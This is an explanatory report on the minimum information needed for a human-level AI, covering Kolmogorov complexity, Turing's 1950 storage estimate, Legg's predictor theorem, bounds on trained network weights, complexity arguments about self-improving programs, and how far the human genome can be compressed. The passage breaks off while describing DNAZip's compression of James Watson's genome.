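# How much code and stored knowledge a human-level AI would need, and what compression arguments show about its minimum size

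## What the question asks and how information is measured

This report asks how large a human-level artificial intelligence must be, meaning how much information it takes to specify a machine that can do a person's intellectual work. Researchers have counted the letters of the human genome, estimated how much people remember, and measured how much a neural network can store. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The size of the machine matters because a few good ideas could produce it fairly suddenly if a short program is enough, while progress will more likely come in small pieces from many people if it takes gigabytes of hand-made content.

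The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and with it a fertilised egg grows into someone who can learn to speak and do algebra. The file of a large AI model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more. But the genome is what a person starts with, and the model file is what a machine has after training on a great mass of text, so the difference in size doesn't show that evolution produces far more compact code than engineers do, or that engineers waste nearly all their storage. Before training, a model of the same design fills just as many gigabytes, and almost all of them are random numbers that a few lines of code can generate.

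### Three sizes

Source code size is the length of the program people write, excluding anything it later learns. Inherited information is what a newborn gets from its genome. Learned content is what a brain gains from experience or a network gains from training. The table gives an example of each, using a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) as the machine.

| Quantity | In a person | In a language model |
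|---|---|---|
| Source code size | No literal case; the nearest thing is whatever in the genome sets the rule by which connections between nerve cells strengthen with use | The files that lay out the network and its training procedure |
| Inherited information | The sucking reflex | The list of word fragments the model reads and writes, which its builders fix before they train it |
| Learned content | The names of the neighbours | The weights that lead the model to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" |

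The rows don't line up perfectly. A person has no written source code, and DNA encodes both the brain's learning rules and a newborn's reflexes. In a machine, a programmer may write a rule of English grammar into the code, even though a child learns such rules by listening. The split is still good enough to show which numbers to compare. The genome is comparable to the source code plus whatever else the builders fix before training, though it also contains a good deal that no program needs, such as instructions for building a liver. The trained model is comparable to an adult's memory, including everything learned from school, books and other people.

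### Bits and shortest programs

A bit is one yes-or-no choice. *Algorithmic information theory* (Shen, 2014) uses the alphabet as an example. Five bits are enough to pick out one of 26 letters, because five yes-or-no choices distinguish 32 cases, while four distinguish only 16. For N possibilities, the number of bits is log₂ N, which Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, calls the entropy of the choice. Eight bits make a byte, and a million bytes make a megabyte (MB).

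When some outcomes are more likely than others, a sender can save bits by giving the likely ones short codes, as Morse code does with common letters. The American engineer Claude Shannon published the general formula for entropy in 1948: H = Σ p log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all outcomes. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) explains the theorem that no code a receiver can decode without ambiguity uses fewer than H bits per message on average, and that the best one uses at most one bit more. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so a record of a million tosses of the second coin fits, on average, into about 470,000 bits. This is lossless compression, the kind used in ZIP files, which shortens data so that the receiver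 can restore the original exactly.

Entropy is a property of a source of messages, but a genome or a mind is a single object. If a source can send only two messages, its entropy is at most one bit, even if each message is a whole encyclopaedia. Grünwald and Vitányi discuss the same problem for heredity. If an animal is treated as one choice from all the forms of life on Earth, they estimate that there are a "ridiculously low" number of possibilities, about 2¹⁰⁰. Choosing one would then take about 100 bits, which is far too few to specify how to build an animal.

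Kolmogorov complexity is defined without reference to a source. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops.

A string of a million 1s takes a million bits, or 0.125 MB, to write out in full. The line "for i := 1 to 1000000; print 1" produces the same string with 30 characters, which is 240 bits at eight bits a character. Most of that is fixed overhead. Only the number 1,000,000 grows with the length of the string, and it takes about 20 bits in binary.

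A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed by much. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a counting argument for this that applies to strings of any length. A million tosses have 2^1,000,000 possible records. Fewer than 2^999,980 programs are shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one record. So fewer than one record in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, has a program that saves more than 20 bits. For nearly all the others, the shortest program is roughly the instruction "print" followed by the record itself.

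Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Suppose a friend copies out the coin-toss record and gets ten tosses wrong. On its own, the faulty copy is as complex as the original, about a million bits. Given the original, producing the copy takes only a short instruction to flip ten tosses and about 200 bits for their positions, at 20 bits each. The measured size of something therefore depends on what is assumed to be available already. A genome needs a fertilised egg, a womb and years of care to do its work, and source code needs a programming language and its libraries. Anyone comparing the two should state what they have left out of the count.

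K is difficult to use as a measure because it depends on the programming language and there is no general method for calculating it. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) cites both problems as reasons to prefer another measure in biology. Grünwald and Vitányi give the standard reply to the first, which is that the values of K for any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for long enough strings. It might matter a great deal for a genome, because DNA is read by cells rather than computers, so the translator would have to be a program that works out how an embryo grows. Nobody knows how long that program would be. Although K can't be calculated in general, a compressor such as gzip gives a size that is sufficient, and a better compressor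 may always find a smaller one.

### Exact copies, working substitutes and bounds

K(x) is the minimum amount of information needed to reproduce x exactly. A human-level machine only has to do the same job as a brain or network, without reproducing any particular one. Functional compression means replacing a system with a smaller one that does the same job but isn't identical to it.

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) illustrates the difference between imitating a machine convincingly and reproducing its exact answers. A differential analyser was a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities, so its answers varied slightly. A digital computer could not predict exactly how the analyser would answer if asked for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. A questioner would then find it very hard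 to tell the two machines apart. Reproducing the analyser's actual answers digit for digit is a longer task.

The smallest working substitute is never larger than the smallest exact copy, since an exact copy also works as a substitute. It can be far smaller. If the million coin tosses are needed only to shuffle cards, a random-number program works as well as the record and takes up a small fraction of the million bits. So even a proof that a brain or file resists lossless compression would not determine how small a working substitute could be.

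An upper bound is a size that is enough, and a lower bound is a size below which no design will work. A lower bound is much harder to establish because it requires ruling out every smaller design, including those nobody has thought of, while an upper bound requires only one working example.

"The genome is enough" is an upper bound. People exist, so less than a gigabyte of inherited information suffices for a mind that can learn, given the egg, the womb and a childhood. The argument doesn't establish whether a tenth or a thousandth of that would also suffice. The bound covers only inherited information, and an adult's learned content may be much larger than the genome. It applies to source code only if we assume that the missing translator is short, or that a programmer can write down what the genome contributes to learning without simulating any cells.

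### Turing's estimate

The first well-known estimate of the storage needed is in the same 1950 paper. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague and replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to identify them. He predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. The computer would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹.

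Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which gives the capacity in bits. A capacity of 10⁹ bits is 125 MB. By his figures, that was half the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and about 6,000 times that of the computer then running at Manchester, which held about 165,000 bits.

Turing gave little reasoning for the number and admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that most of this capacity was used for visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10⁹ digits, "at any rate against a blind man". This is an informed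 guess about how much storage would be enough, and it doesn't rule out a smaller machine.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. At that rate, with no days off, they would write about 1.1 billion digits. This is close to the store's 10⁹ binary digits, which suggests he assumed that people would write all of it by hand. His figure therefore covers both the mechanism and the knowledge of the finished adult player. It does not estimate how much code a learning machine needs, although people sometimes read it that way.

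Turing also proposed a learning machine, because he wanted a faster method than fifty years of programming by hand. He wrote that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, and he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He compared the structure of the child machine with hereditary material, changes to it with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. This is close to the modern division between what a system starts with and what it learns. He hoped the child program would be small enough to write easily but did not estimate its size, which most later arguments from the genome attempt to do.

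### What "human-level" could demand

The size of a human-level machine also depends on what "human-level" means. Turing's game sets a fairly modest standard in some respects, since it lasts five minutes, has an average interrogator, and uses typed messages that leave out looks, voice and running speed. Near the end of the paper, he hopes that machines will compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but his estimate of 10⁹ bits does not cover that goal.

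The least demanding reading of "human-level" requires the machine to have one person's abilities. It must be able to learn a trade, follow an argument and approach an unfamiliar problem about as well as an ordinary adult, but it may look up any facts it lacks. Nearly all of what must be built in is then the learning system, and the genome is the natural comparison for it.

A stricter reading of the question also counts the knowledge one person has learned, such as vocabulary, faces, familiar routes and the many small facts of a job. None of this is in the genome. A machine that had to hold it from the first day would need enough storage for decades of learning, and only evidence about human memory can show how much that is.

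On the most demanding reading, one machine would need to hold everyone's knowledge, including that of surgeons, tax lawyers and Tamil grammarians. The total is less than the sum over all people, because people know many of the same things. Adding a second person's knowledge to a store that already holds the first person's takes K(second|first) bits, which may be much less than K(second). Large language models are closer to this reading than to the other two because their training text comes from an enormous number of writers, so the size of such a model's file is a poor measure of how much one person knows.

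## What compression theory can prove about minimum size

A file's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is at most the length of the compressed file plus the length of the program that restores it. If a 1,000 MB file shrinks to 300 MB and the restoring program takes 1 MB, K is at most 301 MB, even if nobody understands why the method worked. Every string has an upper bound of this kind because, as Chaitin showed in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974), a program can contain the string and print it, using only a fixed number of extra bits.

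To prove that 301 MB is also the minimum, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Running them all wouldn't be enough, because some would still be running a year later and might either print the file eventually or never stop. Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs stop. A searcher can therefore keep finding shorter programs without knowing whether the latest one is the shortest. Looking for a working substitute instead of an exact copy doesn't avoid this problem, since most nontrivial problems of program minimisation are unsolvable, as Schubert noted in *Iterated limiting recursion* (1974).

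### Chaitin's limit

Chaitin also found a limit on what formal systems can prove about the complexity of particular strings. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer can check every step. For any formal system that covers basic arithmetic and proves only true statements about complexity, there is a number c such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than c" for any string x.

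The argument resembles an old paradox about "the first number that nobody can name in under a billion words," a phrase that names the number in far fewer. Suppose that the axioms, a proof checker and a search loop fit into a program of 100,000 bits. The program searches all possible proofs for one showing that a particular string has a complexity above a million bits, then prints that string and stops. Writing the number "one million" into the program takes about 20 more bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 100,020 bits would print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. The system proves only true statements, so this can't happen. It therefore contains no such proof, and the search never ends.

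Nearly all strings have a complexity above c, because only finitely many programs are that short. According to nLab, an online mathematics wiki, a formal system may contain a proof of this general fact but no proof that any particular string has a complexity above c. The record of two million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above a million bits, but nobody could prove that in the system just described.

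This matters for genomes and weight files because they are far larger than any set of axioms. Chaitin wrote in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982) that the size of a formal system is roughly proportional to the number of pages a textbook needs to present it. In an ordinary programming language, c should therefore be tiny beside the billions of bits in a genome, and it is impossible to prove that a genome's complexity is close to its length.

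Chaitin took the limit c to measure the power of the axioms. Raatikainen (1998) disputes this in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*. He shows that c depends on how programs are numbered, and that for any given system some legitimate coding brings c down to zero. His criticism seems right, so the particular value of c matters little. But every coding has some limit, and stronger axioms don't remove it.

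The failure of good compressors to shrink a file is only indirect evidence that no shorter program could produce it, and that evidence is weaker than it seems. If someone encrypts 1,000 MB of zeros with a short key, gzip will barely shrink the result, even though the encryption program and the key are enough to reproduce the whole file.

### Unlimited running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, and this makes the smallest program for most jobs uselessly small. Suppose someone wrote an examination for human-level ability as a program. It would run a candidate program on a long list of tasks, with a time limit, and return a pass or a fail. A second program could then go through all possible programs in order of length, examine each one, and put the first that passes to work. The second program is only slightly longer than the examination, even if the winning candidate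 takes up many gigabytes. With unlimited time, then, a job never needs much more code than a thorough test of whether a program can do it. (The searching program would fail its own examination, because it would run out of time.)

The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised an orderly version of this procedure, called Levin search. It gives each candidate a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of length, so it finds short, fast solutions first. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, writes that such a search is certain to find a better program if one exists, but is infeasible in practice.

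AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, extends the idea to acting in an unknown world. It considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Hutter's computable version considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, and it needs roughly t × 2ˡ steps for each action.

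Warren D. Smith arrived at something similar a few years after Hutter, he says independently. His paper *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006) is mainly about an estimate from the proteins in human cells, but it also describes a program he calls a "universally asymptotically competitive intelligence", or UACI. The program meets his mathematical definition of intelligence and is "remarkably short", but he says it is not an engineering success because it would take a very long time to do anything interesting.

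Smith calculated, for an argument about the origin of life, that if every atom on Earth tried a new arrangement every nanosecond for a billion years, together they would get through about 2²⁵⁰ arrangements. A search of that size would cover programs of up to about 250 bits, or 31 characters, which is roughly the length of the line that prints a million 1s. Yampolskiy suggests that brute force might discover a self-improving program if the smallest one turns out to be very small, but adds that nobody knows its size. For the search described here to cover it, the program could be no longer than about 250 bits.

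In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney asks whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge. He guesses that the minimum might be the complexity of the hardware or programming language plus a model of the environment, but he doesn't specify the size of that model. With unlimited time, even the model could be small, since the program could search for it.

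A useful minimum therefore has to include a limit on running time. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Kᵗ(x) is computable because every trial run ends after t steps, so Chaitin's limit no longer applies. But checking every program of up to l bits takes about t × 2ˡ steps, which is infeasible beyond a few hundred bits, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

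### Legg's theorem

There is one real lower bound on the size of learning programs, and it holds however much time and data they have. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and always returns a guess at the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity of an endless sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

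Legg proved that if a predictor p learns to predict every computable sequence of complexity at most n, then K(p) > n − c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof constructs a sequence whose every symbol the predictor p gets wrong. A program generates the sequence by running p at each step and printing the opposite of the symbol p predicts. This program is only a few instructions longer than p, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. Since p learns every sequence of complexity up to n but doesn't learn this one, the sequence must have a complexity above n. So K(p) + c is greater than n.

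Legg shows that the bound is nearly exact by describing a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant. For n = 1,000,000, the extra term is about 40 bits. The predictor contains one large number, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have each printed one more symbol than the predictor has seen. It then copies the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually the only programs that still match are those that print the right sequence, so the predictions are correct from then on.

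The theorem applies only to a predictor that learns *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including the one designed to defeat it. A predictor that learns only some of them can be much simpler than the sequences it learns. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if a gigabyte of coin tosses comes first. A slightly longer program learns any repeating pattern, however long.

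The sequences that force a predictor to be large are also extremely hard to compute. Legg proves that one program of fixed size learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. By the 250th symbol, that limit already matches Smith's total for all the atoms on Earth. This one small predictor can therefore learn any sequence that a practical computer could keep printing. However, it works by running all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, so it is as useless in practice as Levin search.

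The difficulty returns if the predictor's time is limited too. For any fast predictor, a sequence that always does the opposite of what it guesses will defeat it, and that sequence is also fast to compute because reversing a guess takes almost no time. Legg points out that a similar theorem holds for measures of complexity that count time. But nobody has shown that a person's work involves such sequences, and people predict them badly too. For example, nobody learns to predict a good pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random number into a long string that looks random, by watching its output, so a human-level machine doesn't have to either.

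Legg concludes that very powerful learning algorithms must be complex. This is true if "powerful" means able to learn every sequence up to a high complexity, but humans aren't powerful in that sense, and his theorem gives no useful minimum size for a machine that matches them. He also proves that, beyond some n, a formal system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. He puts this limit at around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of system and language, and he expects work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

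### The recipe for a set of weights

Upper bounds on trained networks are easier to find. The weights are the output of a computation that starts from three things: the training code, the training data, and a seed from which a generator produces the random starting values. Anyone who has all three can run the training again, so

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c.

This follows from two facts in Chaitin's papers. A program's output is no more complex than the program, apart from a constant, and two objects together are no more complex than the sum of their complexities. In practice, large training runs often aren't exactly repeatable, because many chips work in parallel and tiny rounding differences depend on the order in which they finish. An exact copy would then also need a log of those differences, or a slower run with a fixed order.

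The value of the bound depends almost entirely on the data. The table uses round, invented figures for the first two networks and bases the third on a published estimate. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) puts the largest current models at about a trillion weights and their training data at hundreds of trillions of tokens, or word fragments, of three to four bytes each. For the third network, the table assumes 16 bits per weight, 100 trillion tokens of three bytes each, and a compressor that shrinks the text to a tenth of its size.

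| Network | Weight file | Code | Compressed data | Recipe bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game player that learns only from its own games | 100 MB | 1 MB | none | 1 MB |
| Small text model | 2,000 MB | 1 MB | 100 MB | 101 MB |
| Very large text model | 2,000,000 MB | 1 MB | 30,000,000 MB | 30,000,001 MB |

The seed takes perhaps 8 bytes, too few to show. For the game player, the recipe is a hundredth the size of the file, although gzip would probably barely shrink the weights. For the very large model, the recipe is fifteen times larger than the file, so the file is the better upper bound.

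If the data is already available, the shortest description of the weights, K(weights|data), is at most about 1 MB in all three cases, because the code and the seed are enough to reproduce the weights from the data. Everything else in the weights comes from the data. This bound doesn't show how much of the data the weights retain, which researchers study partly by measuring how fast prediction errors fall during training.

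The recipe bound again does not count time. A user who received 1 MB of code instead of the 100 MB game player would have to repeat the whole training run before the first game. Fortnow compares trained weights to what complexity theorists call advice, which is information worked out beforehand and supplied to a program so that it can answer quickly. He says training a large model often takes months, while the finished model answers in seconds or minutes.

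### Closed programs and self-improvement

The game player in the table is almost a closed system. A fully closed deterministic program takes no input and uses no random numbers from outside. Its entire state after t steps, memory included, depends only on the program and on t. Anyone can reproduce the state from those two things, and writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so

K(state after t steps) ≤ K(program) + about log₂ t.

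A computer that performs a billion steps a second for a century completes about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. Writing this number in binary takes about 62 bits, so the complexity of the computer's state rises by at most 62 bits over that time, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. Chaitin gives the similar example of π, whose first N binary digits have a complexity of only about log N.

Some writers have used this kind of limit to argue that a program can't make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, treats the argument as one of several objections to self-improving minds inspired by the logician Kurt Gödel. A simple version reported by Yampolskiy, that a machine can't output a machine of greater complexity, has an exception. Peter de Blanc described it in a message that McCabe (2008) quoted on a mailing list in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. A machine copies itself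 repeatedly, and each copy's model number is one higher than the last. All the descendants are different, and only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level, so some descendants must be more complex than the first machine. But they exceed it only by about the length of the model number, so the increase is still only logarithmic in the number of generations.

Matt Mahoney applied the limit to self-improving programs. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) had asked for a model in which agents improve themselves without outside information or an outside judge to select the best. His draft paper, as Yampolskiy describes it, starts with a goal that gives every output a score. It then considers an endless series of programs in which each program writes a successor that is better at the goal. The complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n, because the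 program can be produced by starting from the first and counting to n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such systems are possible in theory but could gain very little knowledge in practice.

That may be correct for knowledge, but it doesn't follow for ability. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A commenter on the blog post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. Their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games, so the two versions have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. Yet only the second can play go well straight away, because its training has turned computing time into weights that are quick to use.

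The same example answers an argument Yampolskiy outlines, that a program that can build a more intelligent program must already have been as capable as the one it builds. In a sense it was, if it had unlimited time, but somebody who wants a move within a minute will still prefer the second program. In a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney concedes a related problem with his own definitions, which don't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program that does better when it runs for longer.

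In mathematics, too, a closed computation can produce something valuable while adding almost no complexity. Chaitin treats a set of axioms as a program that lists theorems. The first million theorems on the list are then only about 20 bits more complex than the axioms, but the list is far more useful to a mathematician than the axioms alone. Wang (2018) also reaches a more favourable result for self-improvement, using a formal model in which computable self-improving systems exist. In Wang's simulations, the time needed to find the best program grew only logarithmically with the size of the search space.

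The logarithmic limit does apply to facts that nobody can work out. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, a program can't discover it by building a cleverer successor. Go suits self-play because the rules contain everything there is to know about the game, but the neighbours' names don't follow from any rules, so a machine that needs them has to get them from outside. The machine is then no longer a closed system, and the limit no longer holds. Mahoney didn't count machine learning, education or evolution as the kind of self-improvement he had in mind.

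### Why the smallest program can be much shorter

The blog post rejects another common premise of the argument against self-improvement, that a better program must be more complex. A reasoner that makes its own peculiar mistakes can have almost any complexity, because a full description has to include them. An ideal reasoner can have a shorter description because it has no such mistakes to describe.

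One of the comments compares two programs that describe the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. If each number takes 20 bits and the path lies in a vertical plane, the hundred points take 4,000 bits. The second program is more accurate and also smaller, because it needs only five numbers, which take 100 bits, and a short formula.

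Two programs with identical behaviour can differ enormously in complexity. Adding a million random bits to a program as a comment, which the computer skips, raises the complexity of the text by about a million bits without changing what the program does. Unused material is easy to recognise in a comment, but much harder to recognise in a genome or a weight file.

The complexity of a particular program, brain or set of weights includes its incidental details and errors, so it can't be used as a lower bound on the complexity needed to do the same job.

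### Simple models of complicated data

A machine can also be much simpler than the data it deals with, because it can treat part of the data as random. Fortnow uses a standard method to split a string into structure and randomness. If x belongs to a finite set S, then K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂ |S|, where |S| is the number of strings in S. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the set, and the second is the number needed to pick out x within it. When the two sides are about equal, x is a typical member of S, and the simplest such set is the best explanation of x.

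The two parts can be very unequal in size. Suppose a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is tossed a million times and gives 900,000 heads. Describing the set of all such records with 900,000 heads takes a few dozen bits, plus a short fixed program. Describing the particular record takes roughly 470,000 bits, and nearly all of them identify which record in the set it is. A machine that only has to behave like the coin doesn't need those bits.

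Fortnow then replaces the set with a probability distribution μ that a computer can work with efficiently. Describing x takes about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits plus the bits needed to describe μ. A language model is such a distribution over texts. For a model of a given size, training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of the first term.

Fortnow's main theorem concerns what such a model can do with data that only looks random. Suppose a cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a string of a million bits. The string's complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, but no efficient program can distinguish such strings from a million fair coin tosses. Fortnow proves that if an efficient model fits these strings at least as well as a model of fair coin tosses does, it must be almost exactly the fair-coin model. It therefore needs about a million bits to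 encode each string, even though the seed is only 256 bits long. The proof assumes that the model gives every possible output at least some small probability, which language models do automatically, and Fortnow shows that a slightly weaker result holds without that assumption.

In the blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to a coin flip, which people call random because the physical interactions that determine the result are too complicated to work out. A model that treats what it can't predict as random saves a great deal of space, because it doesn't have to represent the underlying mechanisms. This makes it more plausible that a fairly small machine could cope with a very complicated world. The argument doesn't give a minimum size, because the theorem is about cryptographic generators and Fortnow doesn't calculate how much of ordinary language or vision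 a model can treat as chance.

He also describes a case where a good small model exists but training can't find it. In his example, the data consist of blocks encrypted with a 128-bit key, each followed by the original. A model with the key among its weights could decrypt every block and predict the original perfectly. A training method that found this model from examples alone would have broken the cipher, which is infeasible if the cipher is secure. It may therefore be impossible for any practical training method to find the smallest efficient program for a job, and the smallest one engineers find could remain well above the true minimum.

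## How large the human genome is, alone and relative to other genomes

A genome is a DNA sequence built from four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. DNA has two strands, but A always pairs with T and C with G, so either strand determines the other. Each base pair is therefore one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to store.

The Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) Consortium published a complete sequence of every human chromosome except the Y in *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022). The previous standard sequence lacked about 8 per cent of the genome. The new one has 3.055 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each is 6.11 billion bits, or about 764 MB. A Y chromosome adds 62 million base pairs, or 16 MB. The male genome described in *The first gapless, reference-quality, fully annotated genome from a Southern Han Chinese* totals 775 MB.

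These sizes are for one copy of each chromosome. Most cells hold two, one from each parent, which makes about 6.2 billion base pairs and 1,550 MB. But the second copy differs only slightly from the first, so it adds at most a few megabytes of information. The consortium avoided having to tell two copies apart by using a cell line called CHM13. It comes from a hydatidiform mole, a failed pregnancy in which all the chromosomes are the father's, and its two copies are nearly identical, as *Beyond the Human Genome Project* explains. A mole never becomes a baby, so strictly speaking the upper bound should use the genome of a living person, with two ordinary copies, but the extra few megabytes hardly change the total.

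### Compressing a single genome

Databases usually store genomes as plain text with one byte per letter, so the T2T sequence takes up 3,055 MB. Researchers often quote compression ratios relative to such a file, which makes the ratios look more impressive than they are, because storing each letter in 2 bits is enough to reach 4:1. Deorowicz and Grabowski (2013), in *Data compression for sequencing data*, credit one of the strongest compressors of the time with a ratio of up to about 5:1, or 1.6 bits per base.

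General-purpose compressors often don't manage even 4:1. The popular program gzip replaces a stretch of text that has occurred before with a pointer to the earlier copy, and it gives common symbols short codes. English text gains from both methods. In DNA the four letters are almost equally common, so short codes save almost nothing. Giving every letter a two-bit code would also use up all four such codes, leaving none to mark a pointer. At least one letter therefore needs a longer code, and gzip does worse than 2 bits per base unless the pointers save enough space to compensate.

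A pointer to one position among three billion takes about 32 bits, as many as 16 letters take in the plain two-bit code, so pointing to a shorter match saves nothing. Short matches are also mostly accidental. Wandelt and Leser (2012), in *Adaptive efficient compression of genomes*, found that human DNA is so long that many unrelated stretches match by chance for up to 20 or 25 letters.

According to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, 53.9 per cent of the T2T human genome sequence is repetitive. Much of the repetitive part consists of transposons, stretches of DNA that at some time copied themselves to new places in the genome. The copies have since mutated, and a single changed letter ends an exact match. Yanovsky (2011), in *ReCoil*, gives this as the reason gzip and a similar program, bzip2, can't compress DNA much below 2 bits per base.

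Specialised compressors tolerate the changed letters by predicting each letter instead of copying whole stretches. A letter to which the program gave probability p then costs about log₂(1/p) bits. Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, describe how such a program handles repeats:

1. It looks at the last dozen or so letters and finds an earlier place where the same letters occurred.
2. It predicts that the next letter will be the one that came next at that earlier place.
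3. It moves along both places together, counting its correct predictions, h, and its wrong ones, m. It gives the next prediction a probability of (h + 1)/(h + m + 2) and divides the rest equally among the other three letters.
4. It abandons the match when the recent predictions have been too poor.

After 98 correct predictions and no wrong ones, the formula gives the next prediction a 0.99 probability of being correct. Encoding a letter then takes about 0.014 bits if the prediction is correct and about 8.2 bits if it is wrong. At that probability, a hundred letters with one mismatch take about 10 bits, compared with 200 in the plain code.

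JARVIS3 runs many such models at once, along with others that predict the next letter from how often each letter has followed the same short context. Combining their predictions with a small neural network saves another 1 to 3 per cent compared with a simpler way of mixing them. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* notes that DNA compressors also look for inverted repeats. These arise when a stretch is copied onto the opposite strand, where it reads backwards with every letter swapped for its partner.

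JARVIS3 compressed the T2T genome to about 539 MB, or about 1.4 bits per base, which is 29 per cent less than plain packing. This was the best result in a public benchmark for human genomes at the time, but it beat the previous record by only about 4 MB.

Compression saves only 29 per cent, even though more than half of the genome is repeats, largely because the repeats are old and their copies have mutated. If a fifth of the bases in a copy have changed, even a well-adjusted repeat model needs about 1 bit per base. If that were true of all the repeats and the rest of the genome did not compress at all, the average would be about 1.5 bits per base, which is close to what the best programs achieve.

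The decompressor also counts towards the upper bound, but it is small next to 539 MB. Its working memory doesn't count, even though it can be larger than the genome. For example, one of the methods in *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026) uses about 2,450 MB of tables, but they start out empty and the decompressor fills them again as it restores the sequence.

Szewczyk and Rahmann think there is little left to gain from compressing a genome on its own. They cite *Protein is incompressible* (1999), which found that looking further back along a protein soon stops improving the prediction of its next amino acid. This finding is a good reason not to expect much from longer contexts, though it concerns only one type of statistical model.

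539 MB is a poor measure of how much useful information the genome contains. A transposon that stopped working tens of millions of years ago has collected random mutations ever since, and each one makes it harder to compress. Much of the 539 MB probably encodes mutations like these.

### Compressing one genome against others

Some published figures are far smaller. *Human genomes as email attachments* (Christley, Lu and colleagues, 2008) describes a program, DNAZip, that reduced the genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to about 4 MB. DNAZip stores only the differences between his genome and a reference genome, a standard sequence that the sender and the receiver both have. The table shows the size after each step.

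| Step | Size |
|---|---|
| Whole genome as plain text | 3,170 MB |
| List of differences from the reference | 84.5 MB |
| Shorter numbers for the positions | 15.3 MB |
| Distances between differences in place of positions | 7.7 MB |
| One bit for each variant on a public list | 4.5 MB |
| Short codes for common groups of inserted letters | 4.1 MB |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the first step. Watson's genome had 3.3 million single-letter changes and about 220,000 insertions and deletions. For each one, the program needs the position and, except for deletions, the new letters.

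The next two steps shorten the positions. A position on a long chromosome can be in the hundreds of millions, which takes four bytes to store. But the differences are on average only about 900 letters apart, so the distance from one to the next usually fits into one or two bytes.

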